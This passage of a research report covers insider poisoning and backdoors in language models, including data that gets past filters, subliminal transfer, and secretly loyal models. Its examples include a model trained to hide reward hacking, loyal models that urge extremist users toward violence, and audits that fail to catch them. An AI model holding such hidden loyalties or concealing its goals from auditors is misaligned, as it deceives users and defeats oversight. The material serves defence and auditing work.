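Even a perfect match covers only the weights. The table compares what hashing them would reveal about different changes.

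| Change | Does the hash of the served weights differ from the approved one? | More direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Edited system prompt | No | Compare the text the model receives with the approved text |
| Altered routing | No, if the other model is also an approved one | Record which model answered each request |
| Altered filter | No | Compare the filter's code and settings with the approved versions |
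| Fault in the serving software or compiler | Usually not | Run the same questions on every type of server |
| Swapped weights | Yes | None needed, if the check runs on the servers that answer users |

Customers can't compute the hash because they don't have the file. They can ask the model the same questions every week and watch for changes in the answers. But companies also update models, prompts and software for ordinary reasons, so a change would not prove a swap.

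### How long accidental faults went unexplained

Nobody knows how long a subtle, deliberate change to a served model would last. Accidental changes give some indication, and the best-documented ones affected Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults. The first sent some requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second, a wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips, put odd characters or broken code into some answers. It affected two Opus models on 25–28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

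The third fault was a hidden bug in the compiler for the TPU chips. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving software picks from the most likely ones. The bug interfered with finding those tokens, which made answers from Claude Haiku 3.5 worse for almost two weeks. All three faults were in the systems around the models, so hashing the weights would not have revealed any of them.

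The first fault began on 5 August and ended on 4 September, according to the incident notices in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025). It affected a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when its effect began to increase. Anthropic opened an incident in early September, said on 12 September that it had found the root causes, and published a full explanation on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began.

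According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, Anthropic's internal checks did not catch the problems right away, and its engineers found the causes through users' reports. By late August developers were sharing many examples of poor answers online, and some suspected that Anthropic was deliberately limiting quality or had quietly changed its models. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality on purpose. The faults were hard to separate because they overlapped and produced different symptoms on the three kinds of chip that run Claude. Two users could ask the same question and only one would get a bad answer.

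An insider could probably make a change that was harder to detect than these accidental faults. The faults appeared without any special input from users, many of whom were programmers who notice broken code. The public complaints came around the time the first fault grew, after the other two had begun. A change that stayed as small as the first fault was in early August, or that affected only a few customers, might have lasted longer. On the other hand, Anthropic's engineers were looking for bugs, and a team that suspected tampering would also have searched the records of who had changed what.

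After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous monitoring, but a similar problem occurred in the spring of 2026. On 26 March, the company changed Claude Code to discard old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break. Because of a bug, the agent kept discarding its reasoning at every later step and seemed forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, as well as automated tests. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the bug from Anthropic's staff, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. They fixed it on 10 April.

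Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty change and the surrounding code. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the bug, but the newer Opus 4.7 found it.

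## Inserted data that passes inspection, 2025 to 2026

Training data is harder to check than a system prompt. Anyone who saw the February line in Grok's system prompt could tell what was wrong with it. But there is far more training data to read, and studies since 2025 have shown that examples can change a model's behaviour even when a reader would find nothing wrong with them.

### What an insider has that an outsider lacks

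Even outsiders can sometimes poison a model with text they post online. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the repositories to train its R1 model, and users could then bypass the model's safety restrictions.

Anthropic argues that attackers struggle more to get text into the training data than to write enough examples. Someone who could guarantee that a developer would use a particular web page could add more examples by making the page longer. An employee who can edit a training dataset nearly has that guarantee, though a colleague might still drop the dataset or reduce its share of the training mix.

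Insiders can also reach the private data used in post-training, where a small addition makes up a much larger share of the total than in pre-training. If someone added 250 poisoned examples to a fine-tuning set the size of OLMo 2 1B's, about one example in 3,500 would be poisoned. In a pre-training set of 100 trillion tokens, 250 documents of ordinary length would be about one in 350 million. The larger share also makes the poison easier to find by sampling. A reviewer who read 1,000 random examples from the fine-tuning set would have about a 25% chance of seeing a poisoned one, but would also have to recognize it.

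Companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

The third advantage is knowing how the filters work. Forethought considers an attacker who can repeatedly test data against a company's filter, and suggests that companies restrict who knows how the filter works. Banerjee and Aarne propose dividing the work among teams so that few people understand the whole system. They acknowledge that this would slow the work, might make the filters worse, and would give more power to the few who still knew everything.

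An insider might also weaken the filter. To guard against this, Banerjee and Aarne suggest regularly testing it with examples it should catch. This would expose a broken filter, but it can't show whether a working one would detect a new kind of poisoned data.

### How many documents are enough?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, poisoning a larger model would require more documents, because larger models train on more data.

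The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions and trained three models for each combination of model size, data amount and number of poisoned documents.

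The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This behaviour is harmless, and it is easy to measure because gibberish is much less predictable than normal text. One hundred documents were too few to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

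In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo.

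These results don't show that an insider could teach a model any behaviour with 250 documents. A model only has to learn one association to produce gibberish, and almost any nonsense counts as success. A model that plants subtle flaws in software has to write code that works, choose a suitable place for the flaw and make it look like an ordinary mistake. The fine-tuning experiment involved a more harmful behaviour, but the model probably already knew how to answer many of the harmful requests and only had to learn when to stop refusing. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or bypass safeguards than ones that produce gibberish.

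Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment with a model backdoored to switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The rate depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the training data, and the researchers could not explain why.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more complex behaviour could be planted during pre-training and survive later training. They pre-trained three models on 100 billion tokens each, then used only clean data for the fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning that turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

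The backdoor survived all three stages of post-training. When 0.1% of the pre-training data was poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts containing the more effective of two triggers. The figure was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. The rate for a single attempt is probably lower. The poisoned models almost never ran the command without a trigger, and they did about as well as clean models on ability tests.

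That 0.1% amounts to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in Souly's 250 documents. But the attack had some success with about 500,000 poisoned tokens, close to the 420,000 in those documents. Training a model to take a dangerous action reliably may therefore require far more data than training it to produce gibberish, but getting it to do so occasionally may not. Occasional success may be enough for an attacker whose model reaches millions of users.

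### How good would a filter have to be?

Banerjee and Aarne use the 250-document result to work out how accurate a data filter would need to be. They imagine a model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 100 trillion tokens, and assume that 250 documents averaging 1,150 tokens would be enough to plant a backdoor. If a filter catches some of the poison, the attacker has to supply more:

documents needed = 250 ÷ (share of poisoned documents that the filter misses)

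| Share of poison the filter catches | Documents needed | Tokens needed | Share of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,500 | 0.00000029% |
| 99% | 25,000 | about 29 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | about 288 million | 0.00029% |

Even against the best filter in the table, the poison is a tiny part of the data, and a language model could write 250,000 documents cheaply. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters would let through enough poison to affect a model.

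The average length they use is lower than the 1,680 tokens that Souly and colleagues give, but correcting it raises the last figure only to 420 million tokens. Their assumption that 250 documents would still be enough is much less certain. The hypothetical model has about 385 times the size and training data of the largest model in the experiments. The number of documents needed stayed nearly constant only across a twentyfold range of model sizes, so the extrapolation is reasonable as a warning but not as a prediction.

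The calculation also assumes that the filter never removes clean text, as Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge. If it wrongly removed 1% of the clean text, the developer would lose a trillion tokens. Poison would then make up about one part in 3,500 of the removed text, so staff who checked samples of it would rarely see any poison.

In another respect, the arithmetic is too pessimistic, because it treats each document as a separate chance to get past the filter. The 250,000 documents all teach the same behaviour, so they probably have something in common. A developer that looked for groups of similar documents among the rejected text might notice the attack and use what it learned to find the 250 that got through.

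The first row of the table may be the most realistic for an insider. A filter's 99.9% success rate would come from tests on known kinds of poison, and may not hold for data written by someone who has studied the filter. An insider who can add data after the filter has run avoids it entirely.

### Data with nothing suspicious in it

Three lines of research published since 2025 concern data that filters can miss because neither the trigger nor the unwanted behaviour is visible in it.

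The first is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) explains their finding that a "student" model trained on the answers of a "teacher" model can acquire one of the teacher's traits, even if the answers are unrelated to it. In the best-known example, a teacher with a preference for owls produced sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers acquired the same preference.

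In the original experiments, this worked only if the teacher and student came from the same pre-trained model. A Qwen model trained on numbers from GPT-4.1 did not pick up the preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) showed that a shared base model makes subliminal learning much stronger but isn't strictly necessary for it. When teacher and student came from the same small Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any student in the comparison group, and their typical increase was 35 percentage points. When the two models started from different weights and saw their data in a different order, only 19% of students did, and their typical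 increase was less than one point. Most of the detailed experiments used models with 160 million weights, and all of them concerned harmless preferences for animals, trees or colours.

More serious traits can pass from teacher to student. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, gave a Qwen teacher a backdoor that made it answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names or French, answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never on the others. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

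In these two experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the finished text. A student trained only on the text needed 50 times as many number sequences, 4.5 million, to pick up the French backdoor, and finished at 8.5%. Dubiński and colleagues also tried to pass a letter-counting skill from Qwen to a model from another family, Nvidia's Nemotron, and found no effect. They don't claim to know how much these results matter in commercial training.

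In 2025, Betley and colleagues described a second kind of hidden data poisoning, the inductive backdoor. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a model with an inductive backdoor learns both the trigger and the bad behaviour by generalizing from its training examples, so neither has to appear in the data. Searching the data for a known trigger would therefore find nothing.

Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique for detecting such data, but later tests give some hope. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues tried filters on two datasets from the inductive-backdoor research. A language model that was told what the attack was caught every poisoned example in both and wrongly flagged almost nothing else. A filter based on unusual word frequencies caught every poisoned example in one dataset and none in the other. A developer that doesn't know which attack to expect would probably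 do worse than the language model did.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat found a related effect without a trigger in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 question-and-answer examples about subjects such as economics, music and workplace policy. All the datasets passed OpenAI's moderation checks, and all but one, on food safety, were factually defensible. A model trained on 200 right-leaning answers about economics also moved to the right on criminal justice and the environment. Left-leaning answers had the opposite effect, and the models' scores on a mathematics test barely changed.

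The researchers also asked leading questions designed to draw out extreme views, and scored the answers from 0 to 1. On the far-right questions, GPT-4.1 scored 0.09 before fine-tuning and 0.28 after the right-leaning economics training. But the same training raised its score on the far-left questions from 0.11 to 0.31. Some of the change may therefore have come from the model becoming less cautious and agreeing more readily with whatever a question implied. These models had no trigger, so an evaluator who asked them about politics would have a good chance of noticing the change. A reviewer of the training data, however, could read all 200 examples, find each one reasonable and miss their combined effect.

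Phantom Transfer, the third kind, builds on subliminal learning but does not need a shared base model. Draganov and colleagues used it to make models favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The training examples looked like short, ordinary answers to everyday requests. The researchers fine-tuned four models from three families on these examples, then asked each model 50 questions about preferences such as its favourite leader or country. Models trained on clean data almost never named the chosen target.

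They then tried 11 ways of cleaning the data. The methods with reported detection rates caught at most 6% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged about the same proportion of examples in clean data. The table gives the share of questions on which GPT-4.1 named the target after each of three treatments. In the first, which served only as a comparison, the researchers removed a tenth of the examples at random. In the second, a language model that knew the attack and its target chose which examples to remove. In the third, another model rewrote every answer.

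| Target | Random removal | Removal by an informed model | Rewriting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Each test had 50 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Rewriting helped in every case, but the preference for Stalin was the only one it came close to removing. In a separate test on the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, a classifier trained on real examples of the poison stopped the Stalin attack completely but failed against the other three.

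The attack's strength varied unpredictably. After training on pro-Reagan data, a Qwen model named Reagan 96% of the time, while a newer Gemma model did so only 6% of the time. Unlike in Souly's experiments, success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, not the number of poisoned examples. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Most of the main experiments used data that was entirely poisoned, so an insider who could add only a few hundred examples to a large dataset would probably achieve little, while one who controlled how the company produced a whole dataset would have a much better chance.

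Questioning the finished model also worked better than filtering the data. When Draganov and colleagues asked models directly about their preferences, a judging model flagged something odd in every test of the simple pro-Reagan attack and in 30% of tests of a clean model. Direct questions worked much less well on a version that showed its preference only after a trigger. The researchers didn't test whether people reading the data would see patterns that the automated filters missed, and they studied only preferences, not actions such as writing flawed code.

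### Repairing a poisoned model

After discovering that a model is poisoned, a developer first has to find the data responsible. If the examples openly show the bad behaviour, staff can search for them. Banerjee and Aarne think that searching for the data behind a known behaviour should be easier than filtering out every possible poison, but they still list it as an unsolved problem. Developers can also try data attribution, which means tracing a model's behaviour back to the training examples that caused it.

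Neither approach is likely to be enough for data like that in *Phantom Transfer*, where most of the examples look harmless. Investigators would have to rely on records of where the data came from. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the source of each item, every filter or change applied to it and, for synthetic data, which model generated it. They also recommend storing the records so that no one can quietly alter them, and requiring more than one person to approve changes to a dataset. With such records, investigators can look for everything a suspect added, whatever it contains.

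They should then remove all of it. Deleting only the examples that look suspicious isn't safe, because in the experiments with the informed model, the examples it left behind still changed GPT-4.1's preferences.

The developer next chooses a checkpoint from before the model was trained on any of this data. If the insider tampered only with post-training, the developer can return to the end of pre-training and repeat the later stages, which usually cost much less than pre-training. Poison in the pre-training data can require repeating far more. If 250 documents are spread evenly through 100 trillion tokens, one appears about every 400 billion tokens. The last clean checkpoint comes from the first 0.4% of the run, so the developer has to repeat nearly all of it.

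A later checkpoint might be good enough. In Souly's experiments, the backdoor appeared only after a model had seen roughly 100 or more poisoned documents. If the training data contained 250 of them, a developer could keep about 40% of the run by accepting a checkpoint from just before that point. This would be risky, because nobody knows the corresponding number for other behaviours or for much larger models.

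The evidence that further training on clean data removes a backdoor is poor, though this would be cheaper than retraining from a clean checkpoint. Souly and colleagues saw a backdoor fade only slowly, the one planted by Hu and colleagues survived all of post-training, and safety training had already failed to remove the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*. Retraining from a clean checkpoint avoids doubt about whether the old behaviour remains, provided the developer has found all the bad data.

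The developer can check the result by testing the new model for the behaviour it found in the old one. It may also be able to look for traits it didn't know about. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports a method that identifies subliminally acquired traits from the changes fine-tuning makes to a model, without using the training data. This could help when records are missing, though a preference that fine-tuning has just added is probably easier to find than a rare behaviour learned during pre-training.

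The developer also has to check other models that learned from the poisoned one. Forethought recommends particular caution with data generated partway through training, and suggests that companies check where it came from before using it. Research on subliminal learning suggests starting with models that share the poisoned model's base, since traits pass between them most easily. A successor pre-trained from scratch is at less risk from this effect, but *Phantom Transfer* shows that a different base model does not guarantee protection.

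A search for text written by the poisoned model may miss some of its influence. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the training text itself and the teacher only supplies probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues used this method to pass on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* also describes research in which a model influenced a student by selecting existing examples. A developer therefore needs to know which models taught each new model and which wrote, graded or selected its training data.

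*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* points out that safety classifiers, the models that screen a deployed model's inputs and outputs, can also be poisoned.

Even with complete records, a company can repair only its own models. Users may have published the poisoned model's answers online or used them to train other models, and the company can't withdraw that text.

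## Hidden loyalties: the idea and the first tests, 2025 to 2026

The poisoned models in *Phantom Transfer* would name Ronald Reagan as their favourite leader, but nobody tested whether they would act in his interests, as a model with a hidden loyalty would. Researchers described the danger of hidden loyalties in 2025 and built the first small examples in 2026.

### From coups to a technical problem

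Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, asked how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, even an established democracy. They point out that even dictators currently depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Someone whose AI systems could do all that work would no longer need these people's consent.

The systems might be openly loyal to that person. For example, a head of state could insist on military AI that puts his or her orders first. The systems might also be secretly loyal, seeming to serve the law and the public while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues compare secretly loyal systems to human spies, except that a whole AI workforce could consist of copies of a few compromised models.

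They think government officials or foreign powers could create secret loyalties, but that the leaders of AI companies pose the greatest risk. In their scenario, a chief executive tells the company's AI systems, without anyone else knowing, to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Each generation then does the same to its successor until loyal models control military equipment.

This would take AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy, and armies willing to rely on it. Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that AI in April 2025 was far from this. Some of the gap has since closed. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, frontier models now serve millions of military personnel on classified networks, help select targets, and increasingly automate the development of their successors.

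A hidden loyalty could be useful to someone long before it could support a coup. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) treats hidden loyalties as a technical problem in their own right. It defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users.

### How widely and how freely a loyalty acts

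Kwon and colleagues describe secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects what the model does. At the narrow end, the loyalty is triggered only by a particular password or signal, and at the broad end, the model examines every interaction for a chance to help its principal. Action breadth is how much the model decides for itself, from carrying out one act the attacker chose in advance to using its own judgement about what would help most.

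The table gives an example for each corner of this space.

| | The attacker fixed the action in advance | The model chooses its actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation** | On reading a password, a coding model inserts one particular security flaw | On reading a password, the model does whatever it thinks will help the principal in that situation |
| **Broad activation** | The model recommends the principal's products in any conversation where they could fit, and does nothing else for the principal | The model looks for ways to help the principal in all its work, and tries to make later models loyal too |

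The last example follows one from Forethought, which is especially worried about a model that pursues such a goal constantly, without needing a password. The other examples are illustrations, not reported cases.

Many possible loyalties fall between these extremes. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes a hypothetical model that answers 99% of questions normally but nudges conversations about Korea, nuclear policy or sanctions towards the North Korean government's view. An evaluator could find such a loyalty by asking about the right topic, without knowing a secret phrase.

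A loyalty that activates in more situations gives evaluators more chances to observe it. But a model that chooses its own actions may do something different each time, so evaluators can't search for one particular output. Such a model also has to be more capable, because it must recognize an opportunity, work out what the principal would want and judge whether acting is wise. A model trained on much of the internet already knows who the leaders of large countries are and roughly what they want, so an attacker wouldn't have to teach it that, but would still have to make it act on that knowledge.

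### Bias, backdoors and accidental goals

A politically biased model isn't necessarily loyal to anyone. In July 2025 xAI used Grok's system prompt to tell it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports the complaints that followed. People could read and debate the instruction, which favoured a point of view rather than a named person or organization.

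Loyalty to a politician and a political slant can be hard to separate in practice, because a slant helps some politicians more than others. One way to tell them apart would be to see how the model responds when a politician changes position. A model loyal to the politician should change with him, while a model with a fixed slant should start to criticize him. Kwon and colleagues think that public scrutiny, market pressure and governance might be able to deal with open loyalties, such as one written into a company's published rules for its model. Secret loyalties are designed to avoid that scrutiny.

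A fixed-trigger backdoor belongs in the top left corner of the table. It counts as a hidden loyalty if it serves a particular principal, but not if it only makes the model write gibberish. An investigator who finds both the trigger and the response knows everything the backdoor does. A broad loyalty may have no trigger to find and no complete list of responses.

Goals can also arise by accident. In emergent misalignment, narrow training on something like insecure code makes a model behave badly in many unrelated ways. Nobody chose the resulting goals, so auditors can't easily guess what they are. Kwon and colleagues think a hidden loyalty's principal gives defenders a place to start, because they can test for loyalty to particular people, companies and states. Whoever planted the loyalty may also have left records of changes to data or code.

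*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarizes their work, applies the term only to a model that someone has intentionally caused to serve a principal. The definition in the paper's abstract doesn't mention intention. How to classify the best-known case in a deployed model depends on which definition is used.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's views

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) reports that the model sometimes looked online for Musk's position on an issue before giving its own. In one test, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard asked for a one-word answer about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. While the model worked, the screen displayed "Considering Elon Musk's views". It consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages, then answered "Israel", according to Gizmodo's *Researchers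 Find Grok 4 Checking Elon Musk's Opinions Before Answering Sensitive Questions*. Howard found that it didn't check Musk's opinion on less sensitive topics.

Willison (2025) reproduced the same behaviour and thought there was a good chance it was unintended. He suggested that when Grok was asked for its own opinion, it searched for opinions that it or its owner had already expressed. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) also reports that the model had no official instruction to follow Musk.

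xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July, in a statement that Willison quotes. Asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but it knew that xAI had made it, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to "align itself with the company". xAI changed the system prompt to discourage this. The Decoder notes that the new prompt also said a fix to the underlying model was on its way, which suggests that xAI regarded the prompt edit as a stopgap.

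If xAI's account is true, Grok 4 did not have a hidden loyalty in the sense that requires intention. The behaviour also probably did not advance Musk's interests, since it embarrassed his company. But as with a hidden loyalty, the model gave one person's views special weight on sensitive questions, and xAI had not told users. Kwon and colleagues use the case to show what such behaviour can look like in a deployed model, whether or not anyone intended it.

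Outsiders cannot check xAI's account without access to the training records. Outsiders found the behaviour within days because the model searched for Musk by name and displayed the search. A model that had learned Musk's opinions in training could have given the same answer without searching, and Howard would have seen only the word "Israel". An insider could also describe a deliberate loyalty to a company's founder as another accident like this one.

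### Blind audits for a hidden objective

Before anyone had built a secretly loyal model to test, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether auditors could find a different kind of hidden goal. They trained a model to practise reward hacking and to conceal it. Reward hacking means getting high marks from the graders used in training without doing what the marks were meant to encourage. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the teams succeeded.

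The auditors' tools and access differed, which affected what they could find. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, examining the model's internal features could reveal the objective, but asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* instead describes the results of direct questioning as mixed.

Human teams can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes repeating it with AI agents as the auditors. In one attempt, an agent examined the model's internal activity and guessed that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent asked for advice about a trip to Switzerland, and the model told it to pack bottled water.

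A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. The success rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings. Success depended on tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data. Anthropic warns that it developed the agents on the same puzzle, so they may do worse on a new one.

These results are encouraging for a developer that suspects its own staff, because the developer has the weights and the training data. But the model's objective affected even its advice about a holiday. A hidden loyalty might affect only a few conversations, and the auditor would first have to produce one of them.

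### A model secretly loyal to a politician

In May 2026, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger published tests of models with a narrow loyalty of this kind. They fine-tuned versions of the open model Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The models were meant to encourage users with extreme views to act on them, for instance through political violence or sabotage, if this would help a certain politician.

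The training data included conversations in which the model should not act on its loyalty. In some, the user wasn't extreme, and in others the user was extreme but supported a different politician. For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained another 7-billion-parameter model without these counter-examples. They then tested all four models on new conversations written by a different AI model.

| Model | Acted on the loyalty when the conditions were right | Behaved normally when the user wasn't extreme | Behaved normally with a different politician |
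|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7 billion weights | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 32 billion weights | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 7 billion, no counter-examples | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% |

Size made almost no difference. The model without counter-examples was less selective. Many of its mistakes involved politicians from the same political camp, so it had apparently learned a loyalty to a type of politician.

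Lamerton and Roger also checked how much the training had changed the models' ordinary conversations. For each next token they compared the probability *p* that the original model gave it with the probability *q* that the trained model gave it:

KL divergence = sum over all possible tokens of *p* × log(*p* ÷ *q*)

The result is zero if the two models make identical predictions. It averaged below 0.006 over ordinary conversations for all four models, so someone comparing everyday answers would have noticed very little.

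The loyalty was much harder to teach than a simple backdoor. With the same training method, a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer than 900 examples to learn to declare its love for the politician every time a certain odd sentence appeared. The loyal models needed about 60,000 training conversations to reach 70%. Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap to the complexity of the behaviour.

### What the auditors had to know

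Lamerton and Roger used five kinds of black-box test with prompts written in advance. They asked the model about its loyalty, gave it the first words of a confession to finish, or gave it the start of what looked like its private notes. They also removed the chat format so that the model just continued a text, and had it write the user's side of a conversation as well as its own. They ran ten prompts three times each for every kind of test and checked every apparent success by hand.

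They repeated the tests with prompts that reflected five levels of knowledge.

| Level | What the auditor knew | Success rate of the prepared tests on the three main models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the name of the principal | 0% to 17%, depending on the test and the model |
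| 5 | Both the condition and the principal | Not a real audit, since the auditor already has the answer |

With 30 attempts per test, a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%. But at the first three levels every test failed on every model, including the comparison model and three others trained on more diluted poison, for a total of more than 3,000 attempts without a success. Bad luck can't explain this, though better prompts might have succeeded. Knowing the activation condition didn't help, perhaps because an auditor who doesn't know who the politician is can't create a conversation that would benefit him.

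Success rates were still low once the auditor knew the politician's name, but they are rates for a single attempt. Direct questions worked in 3 of 30 attempts on the smallest and largest models and 5 of 30 on the middle one. The same tests on the original, untrained models never produced a verified success. An auditor who thought to ask about the right politician would therefore have had some evidence against all three loyal models, but would have found it harder to recognize than Lamerton and Roger did, because they already knew what the loyalty was. Tests on the models trained on diluted poison succeeded even less often, in 2 of 450 attempts.

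Longer conversations did not solve the problem. Lamerton and Roger used Petri, an automated agent that questions a model over many turns, for 20 conversations with each model at each level. Its scores for the loyal and original models were similar at levels 1 to 4. With full knowledge, it brought out the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models. But the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had no loyalty, also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations.

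Auditors therefore need a comparison. When Lamerton and Roger gave the 7-billion model the fully informed prepared tests, they got a positive result 18% of the time with the real principal and 4% to 8% of the time with four other politicians. An auditor could compare a whole list of suspects this way, but would need to try each name with each possible condition. Fifty names and fifty conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 50,000 conversations, which a large developer could afford. A bigger difficulty is that no list can cover every possible condition, so the right one may be missing.

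The models avoided detection partly because their loyalty often failed to activate in conversations unlike the ones in training, even with the right user and the right politician. Under Petri's fully informed questioning, the models trained on diluted poison almost never acted on the loyalty. This made it harder to find but also less useful to the principal. Lamerton and Roger think that an attacker with more resources and better data could make it more reliable.

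The experiment leaves out much of what would matter at a frontier developer. The models were small and already old in 2026, and they served one politician in one conspicuous way. Lamerton and Roger didn't examine the models' weights or internal activity, although simple probes had worked on the earlier sleeper agents.

### Finding the data instead of the loyalty

Lamerton and Roger had more success when they looked for the poisoned training examples. They mixed roughly the same number of poisoned conversations with increasing numbers of ordinary ones, making three datasets that were 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% poisoned. Models trained on these datasets acted on the loyalty 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of the time, respectively. These differences are within the margin of error, so dilution did not clearly weaken the loyalty.

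They then had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, read 100 random conversations from each dataset and rate how concerning they were from 1 to 5.

| Share of the dataset that was poisoned | Conversations with the highest rating | Actually poisoned | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Precision, the share of flagged conversations that were really poisoned, fell from 71% to 33% because the monitor raised two false alarms each time while there were fewer poisoned conversations to find. The drop doesn't mean that the monitor got worse. Random samples of 100 would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations on average, so it probably caught between a third and a half of them in each case. With so few detections, one more or one fewer would change these estimates a lot.

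If these rates held in a much larger dataset, false alarms would become a serious burden. If an insider hid 250 poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set the size of OLMo 2 1B's, the monitor would flag about 100 of them and some 17,000 harmless ones. Reviewers, or a second and more careful model, would then have to pick out the poisoned examples. Lamerton and Roger point out that a single confirmed example is enough to start an investigation.

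An insider would probably need far more than 250 examples to teach a model a loyalty like this one. In the dilution experiments, the models saw poisoned examples about 48,000 times during training. A loyalty that takes more data to teach should be easier for defenders to find in the training data.

But the poisoned conversations in this experiment openly encouraged violence, so a reader could easily have recognized them. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that subtler data could escape a monitor altogether. The filters tested in *Phantom Transfer* caught almost none of the examples that made models favour Reagan or Stalin, though nobody has shown that such data can teach a model to commit harmful acts for the leader it favours.

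### Later tests and access to the model's internals

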